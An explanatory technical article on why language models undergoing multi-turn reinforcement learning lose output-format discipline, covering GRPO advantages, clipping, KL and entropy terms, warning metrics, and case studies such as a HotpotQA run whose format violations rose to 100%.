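# Instruction-following collapse during reinforcement learning of language models: why models stop obeying output-format rules

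## Reinforcement learning over many turns and the role of format rules

Instruction-following collapse occurs when a language model undergoing reinforcement learning becomes so much worse at following its instructions, especially output-format rules, that the training run is ruined. In *CIGPO*, Dou (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, to answer questions by reading documents and to put its answer between a pair of tags. After 50 training steps, about 79% of its outputs on a 1,000-question test followed the format. By step 150, none did. When asked what a certain college basketball player's team competes in, a question it had answered correctly before this training, the model produced fragments of text in several writing systems and no answer tag.

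In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over its next token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. A mathematics exercise may take a single reply, but an agent that searches, shops or runs programs needs a chain of replies with outside material in between. In these chains, the surrounding software uses the format rules to identify where each piece begins and ends.

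### One trajectory, from prompt to reward

A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, including all the model's turns and all the replies from the tools or environment. It starts from a prompt that states the task and the format rules. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a search engine. Under its one-paragraph prompt, the model must reason between think tags whenever it gets new information, put any query between search tags, and put the final answer between answer tags. The prompts in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) are longer because they also include the last two observations and a list of every move the environment currently accepts. The model must pick one of those moves and write it between action tags.

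In one of Dou's successful trajectories, the model must identify the American cinema chain, majority-owned by the Chinese conglomerate Dalian Wanda Group, that now operates the Cineplex Odeon Theatres. In its first turn, the model reasons that evidence block 4, on the Cineplex Odeon Corporation, could help. It then writes a tool call, which is short structured text between tool-call tags that names a function ("read") and gives the block number (4).

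The parser, a program that scans the model's output for the expected tags and extracts the text between them, then finds the call. The environment runs it, and the text of block 4 goes into the model's context between tool-response tags. In its second turn, the model reasons that AMC acquired Cineplex Odeon and writes "AMC Theatres" between answer tags. The scoring program extracts those two words, compares them with the reference answer using F1, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1, and returns a reward of 1.

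Jin and colleagues print their version of this loop in full. The model stops generating when it writes a closing search tag, a closing answer tag or its end-of-text marker. If the output contains a complete pair of search tags, the program runs the query and appends the results. If it contains a complete pair of answer tags, the trajectory ends. Otherwise, the program appends "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and the model tries again with one fewer action in its budget.

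The trajectory includes search results that the model did not write, so Jin and colleagues leave the tokens in those results out of the update. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way gave answers that exactly matched the reference 43.1% of the time, averaged over seven question sets, compared with 34.3% when the tokens were included.

### What a format error costs

A person reading a chat reply will hardly notice a missing closing tag, but a parser needs it. In the cinema example, if the model had left the tool-call tag open, the environment would have had no call to run, block 4 would never have reached the context, and the model would have had to answer from memory. If the model had left out the answer tags, the scoring program would have found nothing to compare, even with the right answer in the output.

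The reward then makes the loss official. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, multiply the F1 score by a format check worth either 1 or 0, so a correct answer in a broken format earns exactly what a wrong one earns. In Dou's set-up it earns less: a well-formed wrong answer gets 0 and any format violation gets −2. Milder schemes exist. The household and shopping agents in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization* receive 10 for success and lose only 0.1 for an invalid action, and Jin and colleagues used no format reward at all because their models already kept to the structure well. (Some of these choices have side effects, which can themselves teach a model to leave the answer out.)

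The chance of at least one format error grows with the number of turns. Suppose a model breaks the format in 2 turns out of 100, independently each time. A single reply is then correctly formatted 98% of the time, but a trajectory of 50 turns, the limit for the household agents just mentioned, is free of format errors only about 36% of the time. Most of these errors are harmless if the environment allows a retry. But if one error voids the whole trajectory, the model fails most of its attempts, even though the same error rate per turn would go unnoticed in a chat.

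### How the reward reaches the tokens

Most of the training algorithms in this field descend from the policy gradient, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take as their starting point. For a sampled batch of $N$ tokens it is

$$g=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

$\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy they define. $a_t$ is the token the model wrote at position $t$, and $s_t$ is everything in its context before that token. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more probable. The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better or worse the outcome was than a baseline, and $g$, the average over the batch, is the direction in which the weights move. The update makes a token more probable if its advantage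 is positive and less probable if it is negative. In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the multi-turn case as a sum over turns and, within each turn, over tokens. The update therefore treats a ten-turn trajectory as a long list of tokens, each with an advantage attached.

The algorithms differ in where the advantage comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method of Schulman and colleagues, trains a value function to predict the reward, and for language models this is usually a second network about as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. GRPO samples several trajectories for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

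$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of trajectories in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of trajectory $i$, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for a broken format. A group of four with one correct answer, two wrong answers, and one broken format then has a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of √0.5, or about 0.71.

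| Trajectory | Outcome | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct, well-formed | 1 | 1.41 |
| B | wrong, well-formed | 0 | 0 |
| C | wrong, well-formed | 0 | 0 |
| D | closing answer tag missing | −1 | −1.41 |

*DeepSeekMath*'s outcome-reward version assigns a trajectory's advantage to every token in it, and *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to trajectories of many turns. So in A, the tags, the reasoning, the tool call and any idle filler all get +1.41. In D, the only mistake was a missing tag at the end, but the correct opening tag, the correct tool call and the sensible reasoning all get −1.41. The error can be isolated only statistically, over many groups in which trajectories missing the tag keep getting negative advantages.

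Training can also penalize formatting tokens for errors unrelated to format. If D were another well-formed wrong answer, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and 0. The advantages would be 1.73 for A and −0.58 for each of the other three, so training would push down correctly placed tags in three of the four trajectories. In theory, the upward push on A's tags offsets this, since the advantages in a group sum to zero, but the offset is only approximate in practice because trajectories differ in length and content. Wu and colleagues single out the opening think tag, which starts both good and bad trajectories. It receives large conflicting signals, which make its probability swing.

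Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all the samples succeed or nearly all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The same format error can therefore get very different advantages in different groups. For example, a group of eight trajectories with the household agents' rewards might contain one success at 10, one failure with a single invalid action at −0.1, and six failures with no invalid actions at 0. The trajectory with the invalid action gets an advantage of −0.40 and the other failures get −0.37, so the format penalty makes little difference. If the success were instead a failure with no invalid actions, the trajectory with the invalid action would get −2.65. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward signal.

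### Clipping, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus

Training systems often take several update steps on one batch of trajectories, and Schulman and colleagues found that with the bare policy gradient this tends to produce destructively large changes. The full GRPO objective, which training maximises, therefore contains two brakes:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big\}\right]$$

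$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}\qquad D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

The expectation $\mathbb E$ averages over prompts and sampled groups. For a prompt $q$, $o_i$ is the $i$-th trajectory, $o_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token, and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before that token. The length $|o_i|$ is measured in tokens, counting only those the model wrote when tool text is masked. The policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ generated the batch, and the importance ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. Both probabilities in $D_{i,t}$ are for the same token in the same context. The constants $\varepsilon$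 and $\beta$ control the strength of the clipping and of the penalty $D_{i,t}$, respectively.

Clipping replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a ratio of 1.5 for a token in trajectory A counts as 1.2, and making the token more probable doesn't increase the objective further. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped values keeps the penalty for tokens with a negative advantage. If a token in trajectory D, whose advantage is −1.41, has become 1.5 times as probable, the objective uses the unclipped value of −2.12 instead of the clipped −1.70, so training still pushes the token's probability down.

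Schulman and colleagues compared methods on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, though one very bad task result pulled the second average down. According to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), clipping removes the incentive to move a probability further but does not bound the probability itself. All tokens share the same weights, so updates made for other tokens can still move a closing tag's probability well outside the range. Several rival clipping rules exist, and the choice among them affects stability.

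The KL penalty, $\beta D_{i,t}$, pulls the policy back towards the reference model. $D_{i,t}$ is zero when the two models give a token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. If the reference model gives a closing tag a probability of 0.9 and the policy writes that tag, $D_{i,t}$ is about 0.31 when the policy's probability for it is 0.45, and about 6.7 when it is 0.09.

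An entropy bonus is a further optional term, which PPO adds to the objective as $c\,S$, where $c$ is a small constant and

$$S=-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)$$

with $v$ running over the whole vocabulary. $S$ is the entropy of the policy at that position. It is high when the probabilities are spread out, and rewarding it keeps the model trying different things. For reasoning that is often what one wants. At a position where only one token satisfies the format, the bonus pulls the wrong way, though at the sizes in use (0.001 in *RAGEN*, 0.01 in Dou's runs) the pull is presumably weak.

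These terms treat a closing tag like any other token. They slow all changes to the policy, but that may not be enough. The run that ended in garbled text had clipping, an entropy bonus and a stronger KL penalty than *DeepSeekMath* ($\beta=0.10$ versus 0.04).

### Supervised fine-tuning

Many teams teach the format by imitation before any reinforcement learning begins. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises the loss that Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, write as

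$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\frac1{|D|}\sum_{(q,\tau)\in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|\tau|}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid q,\tau_{<t})$$

Here $D$ is a set of prompts $q$ paired with example trajectories $\tau$, $|D|$ is the number of pairs, $|\tau|$ is the length of an example, $a_t$ is its $t$-th element, and $\tau_{<t}$ is everything before that element. *DeepSeekMath* writes the SFT update in the same form as the policy gradient, with the advantage fixed at 1 and the text supplied from outside. The update makes every correctly placed tag in the examples more probable, and none of the text is directly penalized. SFT can also teach a format that the model never produces unprompted, whereas reinforcement learning can reinforce a format only after the model happens to produce it. However, Hao and colleagues note that with SFT the model learns only what the examples cover.

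Models, rather than people, can generate the fine-tuning examples. In *ARLArena*, Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-series models in the target environments, kept the high-scoring trajectories and fine-tuned on those.

### Never learned, lost, or obeyed with a wrong answer

A low score at the end of a run can have different causes, such as format errors or wrong answers. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) defines separate yes-or-no indicators for validity and semantic correctness. A trajectory is valid if every tool call satisfies the format, and semantically correct if it ends in the right answer.

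Some models have never learned the format. Before any training, Dou's model broke the rules in 59.1% of its test outputs, nearly always because it gave no answer in tags, although 92% of its trajectories fetched evidence. Li and colleagues argue that pretraining gives a model much of the understanding a task requires but little of the tool-call syntax. In their runs, the share of valid actions rises sharply in the first training steps, before the model improves much at the task. *ReSeek* (2025), a study of search agents, found that base models, which have had no instruction training, follow the required structure less consistently than instruction-tuned ones.

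Collapse is the loss of a format that the model had already learned. In Dou's experiment, the model's rate of format violations fell from 59.1% to 21.1% by step 50, then rose to 90.5% at step 100 and 100% at step 150. Detecting this pattern requires measurements during training, because tests at only the start and end would show a rise from 59.1% to 100% but not the early improvement.

A model can also follow every format rule and still answer incorrectly. In another of Dou's examples, from a run that used a modified reward and did not collapse, the model is asked what government position a certain actress held. It reads the same evidence block twice and answers "Actress" in valid tags. Of the 3,972 trajectories in that run, 1,251 had valid format but earned no credit for the answer, and 520 broke the format. A falling reward is therefore weak evidence of collapse unless someone also reports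 the format-validity rate, the share of outputs that satisfy the rules.

### Names for the failure, and the task sets

The literature has no settled name for this failure. Dou and Wu and colleagues call it "format collapse". Hao and colleagues call it "structural collapse" and use "catastrophic collapse" for the accompanying sudden drop in performance. Their worst outputs consist of a tool-call tag followed immediately by the end-of-turn marker. Wu and colleagues and *ARLArena* use "training collapse" more broadly, for any run whose performance breaks down. *ReSeek* uses "policy collapse" for PPO runs that ended in repetitive or nonsensical text. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes an abrupt reward collapse and lists Search-R1, SimpleTIR and ZeroSearch as systems where it has appeared.

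The terms "Echo Trap" and "template collapse" refer to the model's reasoning more than to its output format. *RAGEN* uses "Echo Trap" for a state in which the model repeats the same few reasoning templates. Its follow-up, *RAGEN-2* (2026), uses "template collapse" for reasoning that looks varied but no longer depends on the input, which can happen even when every format tag is in place.

Most of the experiments draw on a handful of task sets:

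- HotpotQA consists of questions whose answers require combining evidence from more than one document.
- ALFWorld is a household simulated in text, where the agent has to find, clean, heat, cool and put away objects.
- WebShop is a simulated online shop in which the agent must search for and buy a product that fits a description.
- Sokoban is a grid puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, in which a bad push may be impossible to undo.
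- The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), in its third version, tests conversations in which the model must call several tools to deal with a user's request and the follow-up questions.

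## Warning signs of collapse in the RAGEN experiments

By the time a run's reward falls, the model may be beyond repair, so training teams want a measurement that changes earlier. Wang and colleagues looked for one in the RAGEN experiments of April 2025. They trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three small tasks, Sokoban, Bandit and FrozenLake, and a 3-billion-parameter version on WebShop. In Bandit, the model chooses once between two options with names such as Phoenix and Dragon. Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15, while Dragon gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. In FrozenLake, the model crosses a grid of slippery ice, where only a third of its moves go in the intended direction. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

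Each training step used 8 prompts, with 16 trajectories of up to 5 turns for each prompt. Outputs without valid think and answer tags received a penalty of 0.1. On Bandit and Sokoban, performance rose and then collapsed under both PPO and GRPO, though later under PPO. On FrozenLake, PPO was less stable than GRPO, perhaps because the slippery ice makes the reward hard for PPO's value function to predict. Neither algorithm collapsed on WebShop.

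The Bandit outputs illustrate what Wang and colleagues call the Echo Trap. Before training, the model made varied guesses about what the two arms' names implied, for example that Dragon suggests patience and strength while Phoenix suggests speed and creativity. At step 150, its outputs were near-copies of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon", with no reason given. Wang and colleagues think that training amplifies whatever reasoning shortcut earns reward early on, and that the model then learns from its own increasingly similar outputs. Dragon is the better choice on average, so the model's repeated choice was not yet wrong. It's unclear how much format errors contributed to the later collapse, because the five measurements that Wang and colleagues tracked don't include the format-validity rate.

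### The order in which the signals moved

The reward spread is the standard deviation of rewards across trajectories from the same prompt. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector, which roughly measures how much the current batch would change the weights.

| Task | Reward spread (PPO) | Mean reward (PPO) | Gradient spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | drops sharply at step 40 | collapses at step 90 | step 90 |
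| Bandit | bottoms out around step 70 | peaks at step 120 | step 170 |
| Sokoban | collapses near step 10 | collapses near step 10 | step 110 |

The reward spread gave about 50 steps of warning before collapse on FrozenLake but none on Sokoban. Entropy was also informative, though more through its pattern than its level. It declined steadily in the healthy GRPO run on FrozenLake, and rose quickly or fluctuated erratically in the GRPO runs that collapsed on Bandit and Sokoban.

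The gradient spikes came last, and Wang and colleagues treat them as the point of no return because after a spike even a small update could change the loss drastically and recovery became unlikely. They base this conclusion on watching runs fail. A stronger test would be to try to rescue a failing run, for example by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate.

A low reward spread is also ambiguous. If every trajectory succeeds with probability $p$ and the reward is 1 or 0, the expected spread is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.22 whether the model succeeds 95% of the time or 5% of the time. On FrozenLake, the spread fell while performance was close to its best, so a team watching only the spread could reasonably have concluded that the model had mastered the task.

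### Training only on prompts with varied rewards

If uniform rewards come before collapse, leaving out the prompts that produce them might prevent it. StarPO-S, the stabilized training method that Wang and colleagues propose, trains at each step only on the prompts whose rewards vary most. On FrozenLake with PPO, training on all prompts was stable until about step 100. Keeping 75% of them delayed the collapse to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. With GRPO, the benefit was modest.

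StarPO-S also removes the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. Both changes constrain the policy less, yet in PPO runs each delayed collapse and improved peak performance. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that runs collapse simply because the policy moves too freely.

The filter may also have helped mainly by slowing training down. Wang and colleagues collected 128 trajectories per step and updated the model on 32 at a time, which makes four updates per step. If the batch size stayed at 32, keeping 75% of the data meant three updates per step, and keeping 50% meant two. In that case, the unfiltered run collapsed after about 400 updates and the 75% run after about 420. The 50% run would have reached 400 updates only at step 200, the longest any of these runs lasted.

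The follow-up study, *RAGEN-2* (April 2026), reports that training on prompts with more varied rewards improved performance, but such prompts weren't necessary to prevent collapse. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban four times, each time using a different quarter of the prompts as ranked by reward variance (the square of the spread). Success was 21.1% with the most varied quarter and 11.0% with the least varied. In a separate comparison, the unfiltered run collapsed, meaning its success rate fell below 1% at some point. Keeping only the most varied half of the prompts prevented this, but so did keeping only the least varied half, although peak success was then 29% instead of 44%. Filters that ranked prompts by entropy or output length did not prevent collapse, which suggests that discarding data isn't enough by itself.

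### Template collapse and the mutual-information measure

Suppose a Sokoban agent responds to every board with some version of "I should get next to the box and push it to the target". If it words this differently each time, its entropy stays high, but nothing in the text depends on where the box is. This is template collapse, and *RAGEN-2* detects it by splitting the variety of the model's reasoning into two parts:

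$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

$X$ is everything in the context before the model starts reasoning, and $Z$ is the reasoning text, excluding the action and the tags. $H(Z)$ is the total variety of the reasoning across all inputs. $H(Z\mid X)$ is the variety that remains for a fixed input, which an entropy chart approximates. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much can be inferred about the input from the reasoning. In template collapse, $I(X;Z)$ drops towards zero while $H(Z\mid X)$ stays high.

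Nobody can calculate $I(X;Z)$ exactly for long texts, so *RAGEN-2* estimates it from the training batch. Given $P$ prompts and $G$ reasoning texts for each, the current model scores every text against every prompt:

$$L_{i,k,j}=\log p_\theta(Z_{i,k}\mid X_j)$$

This is the log-probability of the $k$-th text written for prompt $i$ when that text follows prompt $j$ instead. The model only has to score existing text, and the method needs no second model. The simplest summary is retrieval accuracy, the share of texts that score highest with their own prompt. If the reasoning is a pure template, retrieval accuracy is at chance level, $1/P$, or 1.56% with 64 prompts. A finer summary compares a text's probability after its own prompt with its average probability after all of them:

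$$\hat I=\frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i,k}\frac{1}{|Z_{i,k}|}\Big(L_{i,k,i}-\log\frac1P\sum_{j=1}^{P}e^{L_{i,k,j}}\Big)$$

$|Z_{i,k}|$ is the length of the text in tokens. With 8 prompts, the bracket is 0 if the text is equally probable after all of them, and log 8 (about 2.08) if the text is possible only after its own prompt. Dividing the result by a running standard deviation makes it easier to follow during training.

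*RAGEN-2* compared these measures with success rates across runs that used different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filters. The rank correlation with success was +0.39 for the best mutual-information measure and between −0.11 and −0.14 for the entropy measures. Mutual information is therefore the better guide, but the correlation is moderate and individual runs can depart from it widely. When the filter ranked prompts by output length, retrieval accuracy at the run's best step was 91%, the highest in that set of experiments, yet success peaked at 16% and the run later collapsed. The measure's timing is a stronger argument for using it, because without filtering it fell well before the success rate did, while entropy remained high.

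The proposed cause starts from reward variance. The less the rewards for a prompt vary, the smaller the part of the gradient that carries information about the task. *RAGEN-2* derives the bound

$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x)\rVert\le C\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid X=x)}$$

where $g_{\text{task}}(x)$ is the task gradient for prompt $x$, $R$ is the reward and $C$ is a constant. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus have no such limit. When *RAGEN-2* sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the task gradient grew from group to group and the combined gradient of these two terms stayed flat. On low-variance prompts the two terms therefore dominate the update, and according to *RAGEN-2* they push the reasoning towards text that would suit any input.

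This is convincing for the entropy bonus, which rewards variety whatever the prompt, but less so for the KL penalty. The reference model's reasoning presumably depends on the input, so pulling the trained model towards it should help preserve that dependence.

### What a training team can log

In *RAGEN-2*, some runs kept a near-perfect format-validity rate while their mutual information was low. The reverse gap exists as well, since the mutual-information measure leaves out the tags and cannot register a broken one. No single chart covers everything:

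| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format-validity rate | missing tags and malformed tool calls | template collapse; wrong answers in valid tags |
| Mean reward | loss of performance on the training tasks | the cause of the loss; early damage |
| Reward spread | prompts whose trajectories all end alike | whether they all succeed or all fail |
| KL divergence | movement away from the reference model | whether the movement is learning or damage; changes in a few tokens |
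| Gradient norm | unstable updates | slow decline; early damage |
| Entropy | text that is becoming random or repetitive | template collapse; whether a fall is healthy |
| Output length | shrinking or runaway text | changes that cancel out in the total |
| Truncation rate | outputs that hit the length limit | failures in short outputs |

Averaging KL or entropy over tokens can hide a format failure. For example, suppose the policy and the reference model disagree on only one token in a 500-token output, a closing tag whose probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.09. The KL term for that tag is 6.7, but the average over the output is only 0.013. A drift that small is easy to overlook, even though the model now omits the tag most of the time.

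The format-validity rate is more useful when a team logs each rule separately. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a run in which the total reward looked healthy for five steps and a structural rule failed at step 6. An alarm set at a 10% violation rate for that rule would have gone off at step 6, and the evaluation reward sank to its lowest values at step 7. Accuracy is also easier to interpret when split into the share of readable answers and the accuracy of those answers.

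In tasks with several turns, the number of turns per trajectory is also easy to monitor. The search agent in *What Broke & Why* (2026) began taking erratic numbers of turns about 15 steps before its reward fell, and the suggested alarm level is 1.5 times the usual count. The count can also fall. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a coding agent's training reward dropped from 0.351 to 0.050 over 29 steps, while its average turn grew from 650 to 2,397 tokens. In a typical late trajectory, the agent wrote its shell commands as code blocks in prose and made no tool call, so the trajectory ended after one turn. An alarm for this run would also have needed a lower limit.

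Relying on entropy alone to warn of collapse is risky. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a study of agents that earned extra reward for making predictions, entropy fell to 0.095 in a run that was succeeding. In another run, it fell to 0.04 just before success jumped from 28% to 59%. Some runs also go through recurring cycles of rising and falling entropy. A combined alarm did better. It required a steady fall in entropy, saturated predictions and an output length stuck at one value, and it went off 13 to 73 steps before each of the three collapses held out for testing. However, three collapses are a small test set, and the alarm relies partly on predictions that most agents never make.

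*RAGEN-2* uses two of the measures in the table to decide when to stop a run. Training ends if the reward variance stays below 10% of its early average for five steps in a row, or if success stays below 1% at five consecutive evaluations. The variance condition would presumably also stop a run whose model had mastered its tasks, although little is lost by stopping then. A related measure, the share of zero-advantage groups, directly shows what fraction of prompts have stopped providing a reward signal.

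### A crash without a rise in invalid actions

Even a detailed count of format errors can miss a crash. Jian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *C3*, trained Qwen3-4B on WebShop with PPO and a penalty for each turn that contained an invalid action or a repeated query. They followed the run on 500 fixed shopping tasks:

| Measurement | Checkpoint 259 | Checkpoint 319 | Checkpoint 399 |
|---|---|---|---|
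| Success rate | 69.0% | 26.6% | 11.2% |
| Truncated responses | 0.2% | 66.6% | 86.2% |
| Final reasoning block, median characters | 328 | 7,962 | 8,432 |
| Generated tokens per trajectory | 1,043 | 2,536 | 2,667 |
| Completed turns per trajectory | 18.9 | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Total characters per trajectory | 17,965 | 18,739 | 16,648 |

The agent would shop normally for a few turns and then start a block of reasoning that it never finished. The text grew repetitive and hit the length limit before the agent could choose an action. The number of invalid actions that the penalty targeted stayed fairly stable. The program that counted them checked for problems such as unclosed tool-call tags and unavailable tools, and it handled truncation separately. A team watching only that count would have seen little change while the success rate fell by 58 points.

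Whether an unfinished turn counts as a format failure depends on the check. A rule that every turn must contain a complete action would reject unfinished turns, so the format-validity rate would fall along with the success rate. That drop would reveal a problem, but the team would need the truncation rate to see that the model had stopped finishing its reasoning rather than started omitting its tags.

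Total trajectory length would not have revealed the problem either. The final reasoning block became about 26 times as long, but the later turns never took place, so the whole trajectory was 7% shorter. The problem was visible only in the length of individual blocks and the number of tokens generated.

In a second run by Jian and colleagues, with the same task and starting model, the policy stopped too soon instead of writing too much. This run used GDPO, a relative of GRPO that normalizes each part of the reward separately. Its success rate fell from 68.8% to 40.2% as trajectories became shorter and ended before the purchase. Jian and colleagues also tested a direct correction that reverses positive advantages on the tokens of faulty turns. They used it in place of the turn penalty in PPO and alongside the existing reward in GDPO, and neither run had a comparable collapse. That fits their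 view that misplaced credit contributes to the decline, although with only a handful of runs, the difference could be due to luck.

### A collapse that did not repeat

Chance can play a large part in whether a run collapses. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, to answer questions and state its confidence. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and a version of HotpotQA with two source texts removed at random. In one run, accuracy and the reward for correct formatting both fell to zero within 60 steps, while the loss and the gradient spiked. When they repeated the run with the same model and data seeds, it did not collapse.

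A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers a program draws, so runs with the same seed should be identical. But parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. A tiny difference in a probability can change one sampled token, and then the trajectory, its reward and the next update all differ. This is a likely explanation for the Gemma result, though Tan and colleagues did not trace the cause.

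Repeating a stable training run changes the result very little. *LODESTAR* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to improve question answering, repeated a 300-step run on the same training file and got a mean score of 0.5333, compared with 0.5343 the first time. Format behaviour can be much less consistent. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) ran one fine-tuning recipe with three seeds, and the share of outputs without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

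Testing whether a method prevents collapse takes several runs with the method and several without it. Suppose a proposed fix does nothing and every run has an even chance of collapsing. A team that does one run of each kind will see the ordinary run collapse and the "fixed" run survive a quarter of the time. With three runs of each kind, all the ordinary runs will collapse and all the "fixed" runs will survive only once in 64 attempts. Several runs per setting are also needed to reliably measure a delay in collapse, such as the shift from step 100 to step 140 on FrozenLake.

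Consistent results across different settings can partly make up for not repeating each run. Tan and colleagues also trained two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The smaller model collapsed under all four reward schemes they tried with it, and the larger one under all eight. Because all twelve runs collapsed, neither chance nor any particular reward scheme is likely to be the cause. Tan and colleagues suspect the training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, and perhaps a limit on output length that was too tight.

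## Question answering on HotpotQA: when every sample breaks the format

In Dou's run, format violations rose from 21% to 100% within 100 steps. Dou argues that GRPO learns only from differences between samples, so it stops learning once every sample fails in the same way. Readers can check this explanation against the published log of the run's last step. It explains why the model kept breaking the format, but not why it started doing so again after learning the format.

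The training set was 1,000 HotpotQA questions. For each question, the model had at most three turns to read documents from a local pool and give an answer. Dou had two graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, which limited the GRPO groups to two trajectories. The format penalty of −2 applied not only to missing or broken tags but also to answers given without reading a document. The run lasted 200 steps, and Dou tested the model on 1,000 other questions every 50 steps:

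| Step | Format violations | No answer in tags | Unclosed tags | Read a document | F1 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1% | 58.7% | 25.9% | 92.0% | 0.252 | −0.930 |
| 50 | 21.1% | 19.0% | 0.9% | 97.4% | 0.430 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 88.2% | 60.7% | 96.2% | 0.033 | −1.781 |
| 150 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 | −2.000 |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 | −2.000 |

The F1 column counts every format violation as zero.

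The model began omitting the tagged answer before it stopped making tool calls. At step 100, it still read a document in 96% of its trajectories, but in 88% it gave no answer in tags. By step 150, it no longer read any documents, and its text was garbled.

This order doesn't fit well with part of Dou's explanation, that the drift began in the intermediate turns because they earned no reward of their own. At step 100 those turns were still working, but the final answer, which did earn a reward, had already broken down. Some of the unclosed tags may have come from outputs that hit the length limit, as in the WebShop crash, but Dou gives no truncation rate.

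### How equal penalties cancel

In a group of two, the better trajectory gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, unless their rewards are equal, in which case both get 0. Two trajectories that break the format both earn −2, so their advantages are always 0. At step 200, every group in the batch was like this, with a mean reward of −2.000 and a policy-gradient loss of 0.000. Dou calls this zero-advantage lock-in.

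A harsher penalty would have made no difference, because in a group of two, rewards of 0.5 and −2 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.5 and 0.4. A format violation therefore counts no more than a slightly worse answer.

Larger groups cancel less often. If each sample breaks the format with probability $v$, independently of the others, a group of $G$ samples consists entirely of violations with probability $v^G$:

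| Violation rate | Groups of 2 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.1% (step 50) | 4.5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 90.5% (step 100) | 82% | 45% | 20% |
| 99% (hypothetical) | 98% | 92% | 85% |

These figures are an illustration, since Dou trained only with groups of two and samples for the same question are not really independent. In the extreme case, a model might always break the format on 90.5% of the questions and never on the rest, so 90.5% of the groups would consist entirely of violations, whatever their size. The real share is probably between that and the table's figures, so larger groups would help less than the table suggests. They would also only delay the problem if the violation rate kept rising.

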